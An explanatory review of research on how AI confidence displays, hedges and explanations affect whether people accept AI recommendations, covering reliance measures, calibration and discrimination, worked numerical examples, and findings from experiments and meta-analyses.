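# How displayed AI confidence and uncertainty affect acceptance of AI recommendations

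## What counts as relying on an AI recommendation appropriately?

AI systems recommend diagnoses, loan decisions and lines of code, and in many of these uses a person, the decision-maker, chooses case by case whether to accept the recommendation. Designers often show how sure the system is with a percentage, a range, a short list of alternatives, a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", or an explanation of the reasons. Researchers in human–computer interaction study how these displays affect people's choices, mostly through controlled experiments.

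The usual goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition and notes that the literature has not settled on one. It is easy to measure something else by mistake. A display can score well on the most popular measures even when it leads people to accept more of the AI's wrong recommendations.

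### The standard experiment

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early and fairly clean experiment. They hired 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to guess whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each stranger, such as age, occupation and marital status, taken from 1994 US census data. A machine-learning model also made a prediction for each stranger. After 20 practice rounds, each participant completed 40 cases. In each case, they gave an answer, saw the model's output, chose which answer to keep, and then learned the correct answer. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

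Zhang and colleagues showed half of their participants a confidence score, the probability that the recommendation in this case is right, and showed the other half no score. The score took the form "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Participants switched to the model's prediction more often when its score was high, but their final decisions got no more accurate. The researchers reported switching by the model's confidence level, but not separately for right and wrong predictions.

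Without the participant's first answer, researchers can't tell whether the person adopted the AI's answer or already had the same one. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two measures. Agreement percentage is the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the AI's. Switch percentage, where participants could see the AI's prediction, is the same share among only the cases in which they first disagreed with it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measure appropriate reliance and found that 20 ask for an answer before showing the advice. Four show the case and the advice together, and some of those also use the two-step version.

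This design has limitations. Many people who use AI at work never write down an answer first, and someone who has committed to an answer may defend it. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were crowd workers or other lay people, and in seven the "AI" was simulated. Researchers also tend to choose cases so that errors are common enough to study. Zhang and colleagues' model was right 84% of the time on ordinary test cases but 75% in the experiment, because they drew equal numbers of cases from each confidence band. Acceptance rates in the laboratory are therefore poor forecasts of rates in an office, and the comparisons between groups are more useful.

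As for what the display can be, take a tool that reads a chest X-ray and recommends a diagnosis of pneumonia. Alongside the diagnosis it could show:

- a confidence score, such as 80%;
- a range, such as "between 65% and 90%";
- a prediction set, for instance "pneumonia, heart failure or a collapsed lung", which the designers have built to contain the right answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%;
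- a hedge, meaning a phrase that signals doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but this looks like pneumonia";
- an explanation, such as shading over the part of the image that weighed most in the result.

Unlike the others, the explanation need not state any degree of certainty. Zhang and colleagues describe the hope that in a doubtful case no single reason will stand out, and people will be wary because the reasons are weak.

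### Trust and acceptance

Many studies ask people how much they trust the system. Trust is an attitude, while acceptance is the act of taking the AI's recommendation as the final decision, whether or not it is right, and people can have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general and reject a particular suggestion.

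Their own experiment shows the gap. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had counted most towards it. Average trust on a seven-point questionnaire scale was almost the same, at 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them. But when participants had started with a wrong answer and the AI's advice was right, the group with highlights took the advice 38.9% of the time, against 29.6% in the other group.

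Attitudes predict behaviour to some extent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation. Self-reported reliance therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed it. Trust ratings are worth collecting, but they cannot replace a count of people's decisions.

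Records of real use show how people respond to AI answers, but not whether those answers were right. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to label 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. In 28.7% of the exchanges where the user replied to a checkable claim, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. They counted the rest as accepting, which means only that the user carried on without a visible check. Such a user may have looked the claim up elsewhere. Most of the evidence on appropriate reliance therefore comes from experiments, where the researchers know which recommendations are right.

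### Four outcomes and 100 cases

Reliance is appropriate when the decision-maker accepts a correct AI recommendation or rejects an incorrect one. Accepting an incorrect recommendation is overreliance, which some studies call automation bias, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance, or conservatism bias.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. People who reject a recommendation work the case out independently and get the right answer half the time, sometimes by arriving at the answer they rejected. With no display, people accept 70% of the recommendations, whether right or wrong. Display A raises acceptance to 85% for both. Display B raises acceptance of right recommendations to 85% and cuts acceptance of wrong ones to 40%. The last column adds a person who accepts every recommendation without looking.

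| | No display | Display A | Display B | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 56 | 68 | 68 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 14 | 17 | 8 | 20 |
| Recommendations rejected | 30 | 15 | 24 | 0 |
| Right answers found after rejecting | 15 | 7.5 | 12 | 0 |
| Right final decisions | 71 | 75.5 | 80 | 80 |

Display A adds 4.5 correct decisions on average, but it doesn't help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. The AI is right 80% of the time and the people 50%, so each extra acceptance adds an average of 0.3 correct decisions, and 15 extra acceptances add 4.5. Accepted errors also rise from 14 to 17. If those errors are missed cancers, the increase could matter more than the gain in accuracy.

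Overall acceptance points the wrong way here: it is 85% with display A and only 76% with the better display B. Accuracy gets the order of A and B right and then fails on the last column, where a person who never looks at the case scores the same 80 as the users of display B while accepting 20 errors instead of 8. Neither number alone shows whether a display works. One needs acceptance of right recommendations and acceptance of wrong ones, side by side, with and without the display. (The half-the-time assumption does not drive this. In a strict yes-or-no task, where rejecting a right recommendation is always an error and rejecting a wrong one never is, the totals for no display, A and B become 62, 71 and 80.)

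Real displays can behave like Display A. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares AI advice with and without explanations in ordinary language. Explanations raised appropriate reliance, as a share of all decisions, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice also did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against treating the gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

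Researchers also need to count both overreliance and underreliance, because a display that frightened people into rejecting every recommendation would score perfectly on overreliance alone. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 report overreliance and only eight report underreliance.

The four-outcome scheme assumes that a recommendation is either right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that answers from large language models can be partly right, or can concern questions of taste or ethics with no agreed answer. For example, generated code that runs properly but contains a security hole is partly right and partly wrong, and a programmer who accepts it accepts both. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by choosing questions that have an answer key, which excludes much of what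 people use these models for.

### Calibration and discrimination

For display B to work, the decision-maker needs some way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, which might be their own knowledge or the confidence score. A confidence score can be good or bad in two different ways.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency of success: of the cases marked 70%, about 70% turn out right. Researchers commonly measure departures from it by expected calibration error, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. To compute it, sort the cases into groups by stated confidence. In each group, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of cases that were right, ignoring the sign. Then average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of cases:

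expected calibration error = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

A confidence score can easily have a perfect expected calibration error of zero and still be useless. If a system shows 75% on every case and is right in 75 cases out of 100, its expected calibration error is zero, but users can't tell from the score which 25 cases it got wrong.

A system that shows 75% confidence on every case and is right in 75 cases out of 100 has zero calibration error but no discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right recommendations from wrong ones. A second system is also right in 75 cases out of 100, but it shows 90% confidence on 50 cases, of which it gets 45 right, and 60% on the other 50, of which it gets 30 right. Its calibration error is also zero. A decision-maker who is right 70% of the time alone, on both kinds of case, does best with the first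 system by accepting every recommendation, which gives 75 right decisions. With the second system, the best policy is to accept the 90% recommendations and decide the 60% cases alone, which gives 45 + 35 = 80. This is called complementary performance, meaning that the human and AI together do better than either does alone.

A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The measure is 0.5 for the constant score, the same as guessing, and 0.70 for the two-level score.

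Bad calibration can also leave discrimination unchanged. If the two-level system showed 99% and 95% instead of 90% and 60%, the cases would stay in the same order, so discrimination would still be 0.70, but the calibration error would be 0.22. Anyone who took the 95% at face value would accept every recommendation and be back at 75 right decisions.

This kind of inflation is the easier fault to fix. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that neural networks of that period had become worse calibrated even as their error rates fell, and that temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence through a single number, was often the most effective remedy. Temperature scaling doesn't change the accuracy of the model's answers. It also can't make a system that always shows 75% show different confidence for different answers. Fixing inflated confidence is harder for today's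 language models because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, researchers still struggle to compute these models' uncertainty reliably.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Reporting acceptance of right and wrong recommendations separately doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A person who accepts a right recommendation may already have agreed with it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore drop every case in which the person's first answer matches the advice, which leaves two ratios.

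Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person ends up right after being wrong at first when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which a person stays right after being right at first when the AI was wrong. For example, someone who starts out wrong on ten cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer on six of them, has a RAIR of 60%. If the same person starts out right on five cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps their answer on four, their RSR is 80%. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never changes their own answer has the reverse. To score high on both, a person has to be able to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

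In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting words raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights reduced underreliance without simply making people more compliant. They are probably right, but the evidence is thin. The rise in RAIR is right at the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.05), and the experiment could have missed a small real drop in RSR. They also chose the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time, and neither group did reliably better with the AI than people did alone.

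Reporting RAIR and RSR separately is useful when a display moves them in opposite directions, because a single accuracy figure would combine the two effects. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations accepted more good advice than those who saw feature-based explanations (higher RAIR), but resisted less bad advice than those who saw no explanation (lower RSR).

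Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a more basic objection to the outcome-based definition. Accepting a recommendation that has a 90% chance of being right is a sensible choice, but one time in ten the recommendation will be wrong, and the definition then classes the choice as overreliance. It also treats all such errors alike, whether the person's own judgement was nearly as good as the AI's in that case or far worse.

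Their alternative starts from how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree. They call this the reliance level and write it

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers, knows the odds, and picks whichever answer has the better expected payoff. To over-rely, in their sense, is to have a higher γ than this ideal, so the word describes a rate and no longer a single mistake. The framework has four scores:

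- the baseline, the better of always following the AI and always following the person;
- the benchmark, what the ideal decision-maker would score;
- the constrained benchmark, what the ideal would score if forced to side with the AI exactly as often as real people did;
- the real people's actual score.

The reliance loss is the difference between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, which is the score lost by siding with the AI too often or too seldom. The discrimination loss is the difference between the constrained benchmark and the actual score, which is the score lost by siding with the AI in the wrong cases. Discrimination here refers to the person's, not the confidence score's. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the baseline and the benchmark, so each is expressed as a fraction of the most that teamwork could add.

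A rough version for the 100 cases counts all cases instead of only disagreements, and assumes the ideal decision-maker knows which recommendations are right. The baseline is 80 right decisions. The ideal decision-maker accepts the 80 right recommendations, rejects the other 20 and solves half of those cases, for a benchmark of 90. Users of display A accept 85 recommendations. The best possible choice of 85 would give 87.5 right decisions, but they got 75.5. They therefore lost 2.5 decisions by accepting too many recommendations and 12 by choosing the wrong ones to accept (discrimination loss). For display B, these losses are 2 and 8. Telling display A's users to be more sceptical of every recommendation would help very little. One quirk of this split is that a person who accepts everything has no discrimination loss, because they don't choose between recommendations.

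Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern in real data. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people accept too many of the AI's answers. People did accept them more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. The main calculation may overstate the loss because almost every question was unique, which in effect gave the ideal decision-maker the answers in advance, a standard no real person could match. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held up under a more conservative estimate.

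Their framework can also show when an experiment had no chance of finding complementary performance. In a study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, which Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Even an ideal decision-maker would barely have done better than always accepting the AI's recommendations. In a task like that, we can learn very little about a display from a team's failure to outperform its AI.

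## Does showing a confidence score lead to better decisions?

People can respond sensibly to a confidence score and still make no better decisions. Whether a score can help depends largely on how well the decision-maker does alone on the cases where the AI is unsure, which the score doesn't measure.

### A sensible response that didn't help

In an income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues, showing the confidence score affected whether people switched to the model's prediction but did not change their accuracy. Each person judged 40 cases, eight from each of five bands of model confidence (50–60%, 60–70% and so on up to 100%). The researchers had checked that the scores were well calibrated, so the model's accuracy in the five bands should have been about 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95%.

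The experiment varied two things besides the score. Half of the participants saw the model's answer before making their final choice, and the other half had to decide whether to hand the case over without seeing that answer. Separately, half used a version of the model that lacked the stranger's marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. These participants could see that fact themselves and knew the model lacked it. Combined with showing or hiding the score, these variations produced eight groups of nine people.

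Without the score, people switched at about the same rate whatever the model's confidence, so they had no other way to tell when it was unsure. People who saw the score switched clearly more often when the model's confidence was above 80%. The score made little difference between 60% and 80%, and below 60% people seemed to switch slightly less often with it than without it. The pattern was the same when people couldn't see the model's answer, and having an extra fact made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, explanations didn't produce this pattern.

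People who saw the score did not beat the model on low-confidence cases, although Zhang and colleagues had expected them to do so by using their own judgement. The model was more accurate than the participants in every confidence band. The gap was smaller at low confidence, where both did badly because the strangers whose income was hard for the model to predict were also hard for people. Someone who doubted the model at 55% confidence was therefore replacing its answer with a slightly worse one. The score did raise acceptance in the high bands, but people already agreed with the model in most of those cases, so few decisions changed.

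The experiment had only 36 people on each side of the comparison, so it could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points. But the proposed explanation for the lack of improvement applies to many tasks besides guessing incomes.

### When overruling the AI pays

Take all the cases at one confidence level. If the decision-maker sides with the AI in every disagreement, they gain the cases where only the AI is right and lose the cases where only they are right. Cases where both are right, or both wrong, come out the same either way. So at that level:

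AI accuracy − human accuracy = share of cases where only the AI is right − share where only the human is right

A confidence score shows the decision-maker how confident the AI is in each case. At any confidence level where the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting its answer every time is better than overruling it every time. The score can therefore make the pair more accurate than the AI alone only if the person is more accurate than the AI at some confidence levels.

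Suppose an AI shows confidence scores of 55%, 75% and 95% equally often, and all three are accurate. The table compares the AI's accuracy with that of two imaginary groups, novices and specialists.

| Accuracy (%) | Score 55% | Score 75% | Score 95% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 55 | 75 | 95 | 75 |
| Novices alone | 52 | 65 | 75 | 64 |
| Novices, best use of the score | 55 | 75 | 95 | 75 |
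| Specialists alone | 70 | 65 | 75 | 70 |
| Specialists, best use of the score | 70 | 75 | 95 | 80 |

The novices can't improve on the AI's recommendations, so they do best by accepting all of them, which gives 75% accuracy with or without a score. The specialists are also worse than the AI on average, but they beat it by 15 points at the lowest confidence level. If they overrule it there and accept its recommendations elsewhere, they reach (70 + 75 + 95) ÷ 3 = 80%. Without a score or another way to spot those cases, they would do best to accept everything, which gives 75%.

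For any number of levels, the best accuracy that someone can reach by using the score alone is

Σ (share of cases at the level) × (the higher of AI accuracy and human accuracy at that level)

The same calculation shows that a score is also useless to people who beat the AI at every confidence level, since they should ignore the AI. A person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if the person is better at some confidence levels and the AI is better at others.

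Specialists could easily lose most of this advantage. If they decide that 75% is too low and overrule the AI at that level too, their accuracy is (70 + 65 + 95) ÷ 3 = 76.7%, and two-thirds of the gain is gone. The confidence score alone doesn't help them avoid this mistake, because the right point to start overruling the AI depends on their own accuracy, which the display doesn't show. To use the score well, people have to know how often they would be right on similar cases, and many probably don't.

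The rule only sets an upper limit, and people who perform below it can still gain from a score. Novices who reject many good recommendations would do better if a high score persuaded them to accept more, although telling them to accept everything would work at least as well. The rule also treats all cases at the same confidence level alike. Someone who is right 52% of the time at the lowest level may still know that a few of their answers there are reliable, and could keep those rather than accept the AI's.

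### A weak, a middling and a strong AI

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) provides a rough test of the rule because it varied how good the AI was. The researchers asked 135 people on Mechanical Turk to sort 192 images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Most of the images had added noise, sometimes so much that the object was hard to make out. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and answered again, and then learned the right answer.

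Each participant worked with one of three versions of the same image classifier throughout. The weak version did clearly worse than people on these images, the middling version about as well, and the strong version better. The 66 people in the confidence group saw all 16 categories shaded in green, darker where the classifier was more confident. The other 69 saw only its top choice, always in the same green.

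Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% when people worked with the strong classifier and lowered them by 23% when they worked with the weak one. It made no significant difference with the middling one. These effects are small. If people were right 80% of the time without the display, they would be right about 82% of the time with it when using the strong classifier, and about 75% when using the weak one.

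The display also raised the odds that people would change their first answers, by 56% with the weak classifier and 41% with the middling one, but lowered them by 30% with the strong one. So people moved more towards the AI they should have doubted. These figures combine responses to right and wrong recommendations.

The rule explains some of this. The researchers suggest that, with the strong classifier, the display let people keep an answer they felt sure of when they saw that the AI was unsure. That would be the specialists' strategy from the table, and it improves accuracy only if people are more accurate than the AI on those images. Readers can't check this from the paper's results, because it reports accuracy by amount of noise rather than by confidence level.

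Showing the weak classifier's confidence score made decisions worse. An AI that is worse than people on average can still be better on its most confident cases, and a score should then help people pick those out. But the weak classifier also had the worst calibration of the three, so a dark green square may often have marked an answer that was less reliable than the person's own. The rule depends on the AI's real accuracy at each confidence level, but the decision-maker sees only its stated confidence. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues favour this explanation, but they note that their design can't separate the effects of low accuracy and bad calibration.

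Some of the effect may come from extra options, because the confidence group also saw the classifier's second and third choices. The analysis also appears to treat every decision as independent, although each person made 192 of them and each version had only 20 to 24 people per display. The reported intervals are therefore probably too narrow, especially for the 14% gain, whose interval already runs from 2% to 28%.

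### Confidence scores beside other information

Besides confidence scores, AI systems often come with other performance figures, such as accuracy on past data, and users form their own impression of how often a system is right. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) studied which of these signals people rely on. They asked 1,224 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. In each of 40 cases, participants gave an answer, saw the model's answer with its confidence score, made a final choice, and then estimated the chance that the model was right.

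The researchers varied three things between participants:

- the model's confidence scores, which were all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%;
- the accuracy that the researchers stated for it on past data, 60% or 90%;
- its accuracy in the first 20 cases, 55% or 95%, which participants learned only after finishing those cases.

High confidence scores affected people's trust in the model's answers far more than their decisions to switch to them. In the first 20 cases, among people whose model was right 55% of the time, those shown high scores rated its answers 7.2 percentage points more likely to be right than those shown the same answers with low scores. Their rate of switching to the model's answer was only 0.15 standard deviations higher (95% interval −0.01 to 0.31), so there may have been no effect on switching.

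In the last 20 cases, all participants saw the same recommendations, 16 of which were right. Confidence now had no detectable effect on switching. A stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised switching by 0.19 standard deviations. Learning that the model got 19 of the first 20 cases right, instead of 11, raised it by 0.75 standard deviations. Participants gave those 20 cases a lot of weight, even though a model that is right 80% of the time will get at least 19 out of 20 right about 7% of the time by luck.

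Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also suspect that the belief ratings partly echo the score, since both used a scale from 0 to 1. Another likely reason for the weak effect on switching is that each participant saw only high scores or only low ones. Scores that all fall between 80% and 100% do little to help people tell cases apart, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants saw scores from 50% to 100% and could compare cases. People may use scores to sort cases and a track record to decide how far to trust the system as a whole, which would fit both results. Every participant in the speed-dating experiment saw a score, so the experiment can't show what adding one does. The reported results also don't separate acceptance of right recommendations from acceptance of wrong ones.

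*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle icing in flight. McGuirl and Sarter argued that operators who know only a system's overall reliability will struggle to decide whether to follow it in a particular case. Showing pilots the system's continually updated confidence, and how it had changed over time, brought their trust closer to the system's actual reliability than knowing its overall reliability alone did. Pilots may also notice signs of icing themselves, such as changes in the way the aircraft handles. If so, they are better placed than the people who guessed incomes to respond usefully when the system's confidence drops.

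A recent experiment used a task closer to ordinary office work. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people, about half of them students, answer customer emails for a fictional company that sold Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, participants saw eight ready-made replies, ranked by a simulated AI. The researchers told them that the top-ranked reply was right 80% of the time. It was wrong for two of the ten emails, and the second-ranked reply was right for both. Of the participants, 53 saw the AI's confidence in each reply as a decimal number and 51 saw it as a traffic-light colour.

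Every participant saw one display or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than none. The rates below are calculated from the number of correct answers the paper gives for each email. When the top-ranked reply was right, people chose it 95% of the time with decimals and 92% with traffic lights. When it was wrong, they found the right reply 81% of the time with decimals and 86% with traffic lights, so overreliance was at most 19% and 14%, respectively. These rates are low. Participants had read about the product and could compare the email with the replies, so they were probably good at exactly the cases where the AI was unsure.

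The two wrong recommendations gave opposite results:

| AI's confidence in the wrong reply and the right one | Traffic lights | Found the right reply with decimals | Found it with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | both yellow | 66% | 88% |

The paper is inconsistent about which two emails these were, so the figures here follow the confidence values it describes. A red light on the right reply may have discouraged people from choosing it, as Markus and colleagues suggest. Two yellow lights didn't show which reply the AI preferred, whereas 0.57 against 0.43 did. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one email of each kind, and the emails came in a fixed order and may have differed in difficulty. People also did significantly better with decimals on one further email, where the AI's top choice seems to have been right,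 and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### The average across studies

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons. The paper expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

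On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who kept the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. With photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Another, simpler explanation, based on the rule about confidence levels, is that people who are right 81% of the time probably beat the AI on more kinds of case.

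Whether people saw the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The average was −0.12 in the 101 comparisons with a confidence display (95% interval −0.31 to 0.07) and −0.29 in the 269 without one (−0.50 to −0.08). Explanations made no significant difference either. The average was −0.25 with them and −0.21 without. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to put less effort into such features and more into questions like who should do which part of a task.

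The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion for confidence displays. The averages differ by 0.17 in favour of showing confidence, with a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.45. This interval assumes that the two sets of comparisons are independent, which is only roughly true. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit, and also with a benefit large enough to cancel the whole average loss. They make it unlikely that adding a score brings a large improvement in every setting.

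An average near zero can also come from effects that cancel out. If a display raised g by 0.3 in half of all settings and lowered it by 0.3 in the other half, the average effect would be zero even though the display mattered in every setting. The opposite results for the weak and strong image classifiers suggest that this could happen. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded only whether a display was present, so their analysis treated a well-calibrated score the same as an inflated one. They note that they had too few studies to detect how such factors combine.

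Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments, and those that showed confidence may also have used different tasks, participants and AI systems. Any of these differences could hide an effect of showing confidence or create a false one. The researchers had not committed in advance to testing confidence as a factor, so this part of their analysis is exploratory. They also measured overall performance, which can hide a rise in overreliance.

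One of the pooled experiments used AI confidence to divide the work, without asking people to interpret it. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) built an image classifier that estimated, for each image, both its own chance of being right and a person's. A displayed confidence score gives only the first estimate. The system classified the images where its own chance was higher and passed the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Very few of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance like this. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

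In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first released in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analyzed the same 74 papers and offered another explanation for the poor average. They argue that most experiments gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. A typical study had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

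With feedback, humans and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger among studies that showed explanations, where the average was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may therefore help people who can check them against results and hurt people who can't, which could explain why they have no overall effect.

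This result is promising but far from established. The 0.30 estimate comes from 24 comparisons in only four papers, and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the experiments tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. They tested the combination of feedback with explanations but report no such test for confidence scores.

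There is some reason to doubt that feedback is enough to make confidence scores improve decisions. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' participants learned the right answer after each of 192 images, yet those with the weak classifier still did worse when they could see its confidence. Zhang and colleagues also gave feedback after every case, but it could not have taught people at which confidence levels to overrule the model, because overruling it was not beneficial at any level.

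## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong?

Confidence scores are often too high or too low, and people who can't check the AI's answers mostly don't notice. They accept more wrong recommendations when the score is too high and reject more correct ones when it is too low. In one well-known experiment, however, exaggerated confidence made participants more accurate. That result depends on the AI being better at the task than the people it advises.

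### Confidence as a sign of accuracy

People tend to assume that a confident adviser is a good one, which Price and Stone (2004) call the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, they asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had also made more correct predictions. According to a news release about the research (Wake Forest University, 2001), two thirds would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

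Trusting confident advice is often reasonable. According to *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), people are confident when they know they are right, so their confidence is informative. Problems start when confidence doesn't match knowledge, and what happens then depends a lot on feedback.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, had 184 people guess strangers' weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right or wrong on all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs, and they rated the confident but wrong adviser low on credibility. In a second study, this information was missing or cost money, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were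 also less willing to pay for an adviser's track record when the adviser sounded sure.

In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation leaves little doubt.

All of these advisers were presented as human. The four experiments below presented the adviser as an AI, but none used a working AI system. The researchers either scripted the answers and scores or built them from other people's responses. The results therefore concern how people react to a display, and they will become outdated more slowly than tests of a particular model would.

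### Confident when right, confident when wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and then made a final choice. The scripted AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

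The AI's confidence matched its correctness on eight puzzles, where it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. It was mismatched on seven puzzles and medium on the other five. Seeing the AI's output raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the mismatched ones (0 to 4).

Fregosi and colleagues measured overreliance among people whose first answer was right and underreliance among people whose first answer was wrong. They report both as odds, so an overreliance of 0.14 means people gave up a right answer 14 times for every 100 times they kept one. The percentages below are converted from these odds and are approximate because the paper's formula is ambiguous.

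| AI's answer | Confidence | Match? | Odds of the error | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Low | Yes | 0.14 | 12% overreliance |
| Wrong | High | No | 0.46 | 32% overreliance |
| Right | High | Yes | 0.54 | 35% underreliance |
| Right | Low | No | 6.29 | 86% underreliance |

The table shows only that people followed confident answers more often than doubtful ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. For wrong answers, "matched" means low confidence and "mismatched" means high confidence, so the paper's overreliance figures for matched and mismatched answers (0.14 and 0.46) are the same as its figures for low and high confidence.

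Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" for the matched puzzles, in which the AI showed high confidence in every right answer and low confidence in every wrong one. That is perfect discrimination, which no real model achieves. Calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated AI gets a fifth of its 80% cases wrong. Each of those confident errors would count as miscalibrated in this study. The 18-point gap compares results under perfect discrimination with results under its exact opposite, so nobody should expect to gain that much by recalibrating a model.

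The study also had no condition without confidence labels, so neither the 20 points nor the 2 can be compared with the gain from the AI's answer alone. Every participant saw a mix of matched and mismatched puzzles, in which the AI's high and low labels pointed the right way 8 times out of 15, so nobody experienced a consistently reliable system.

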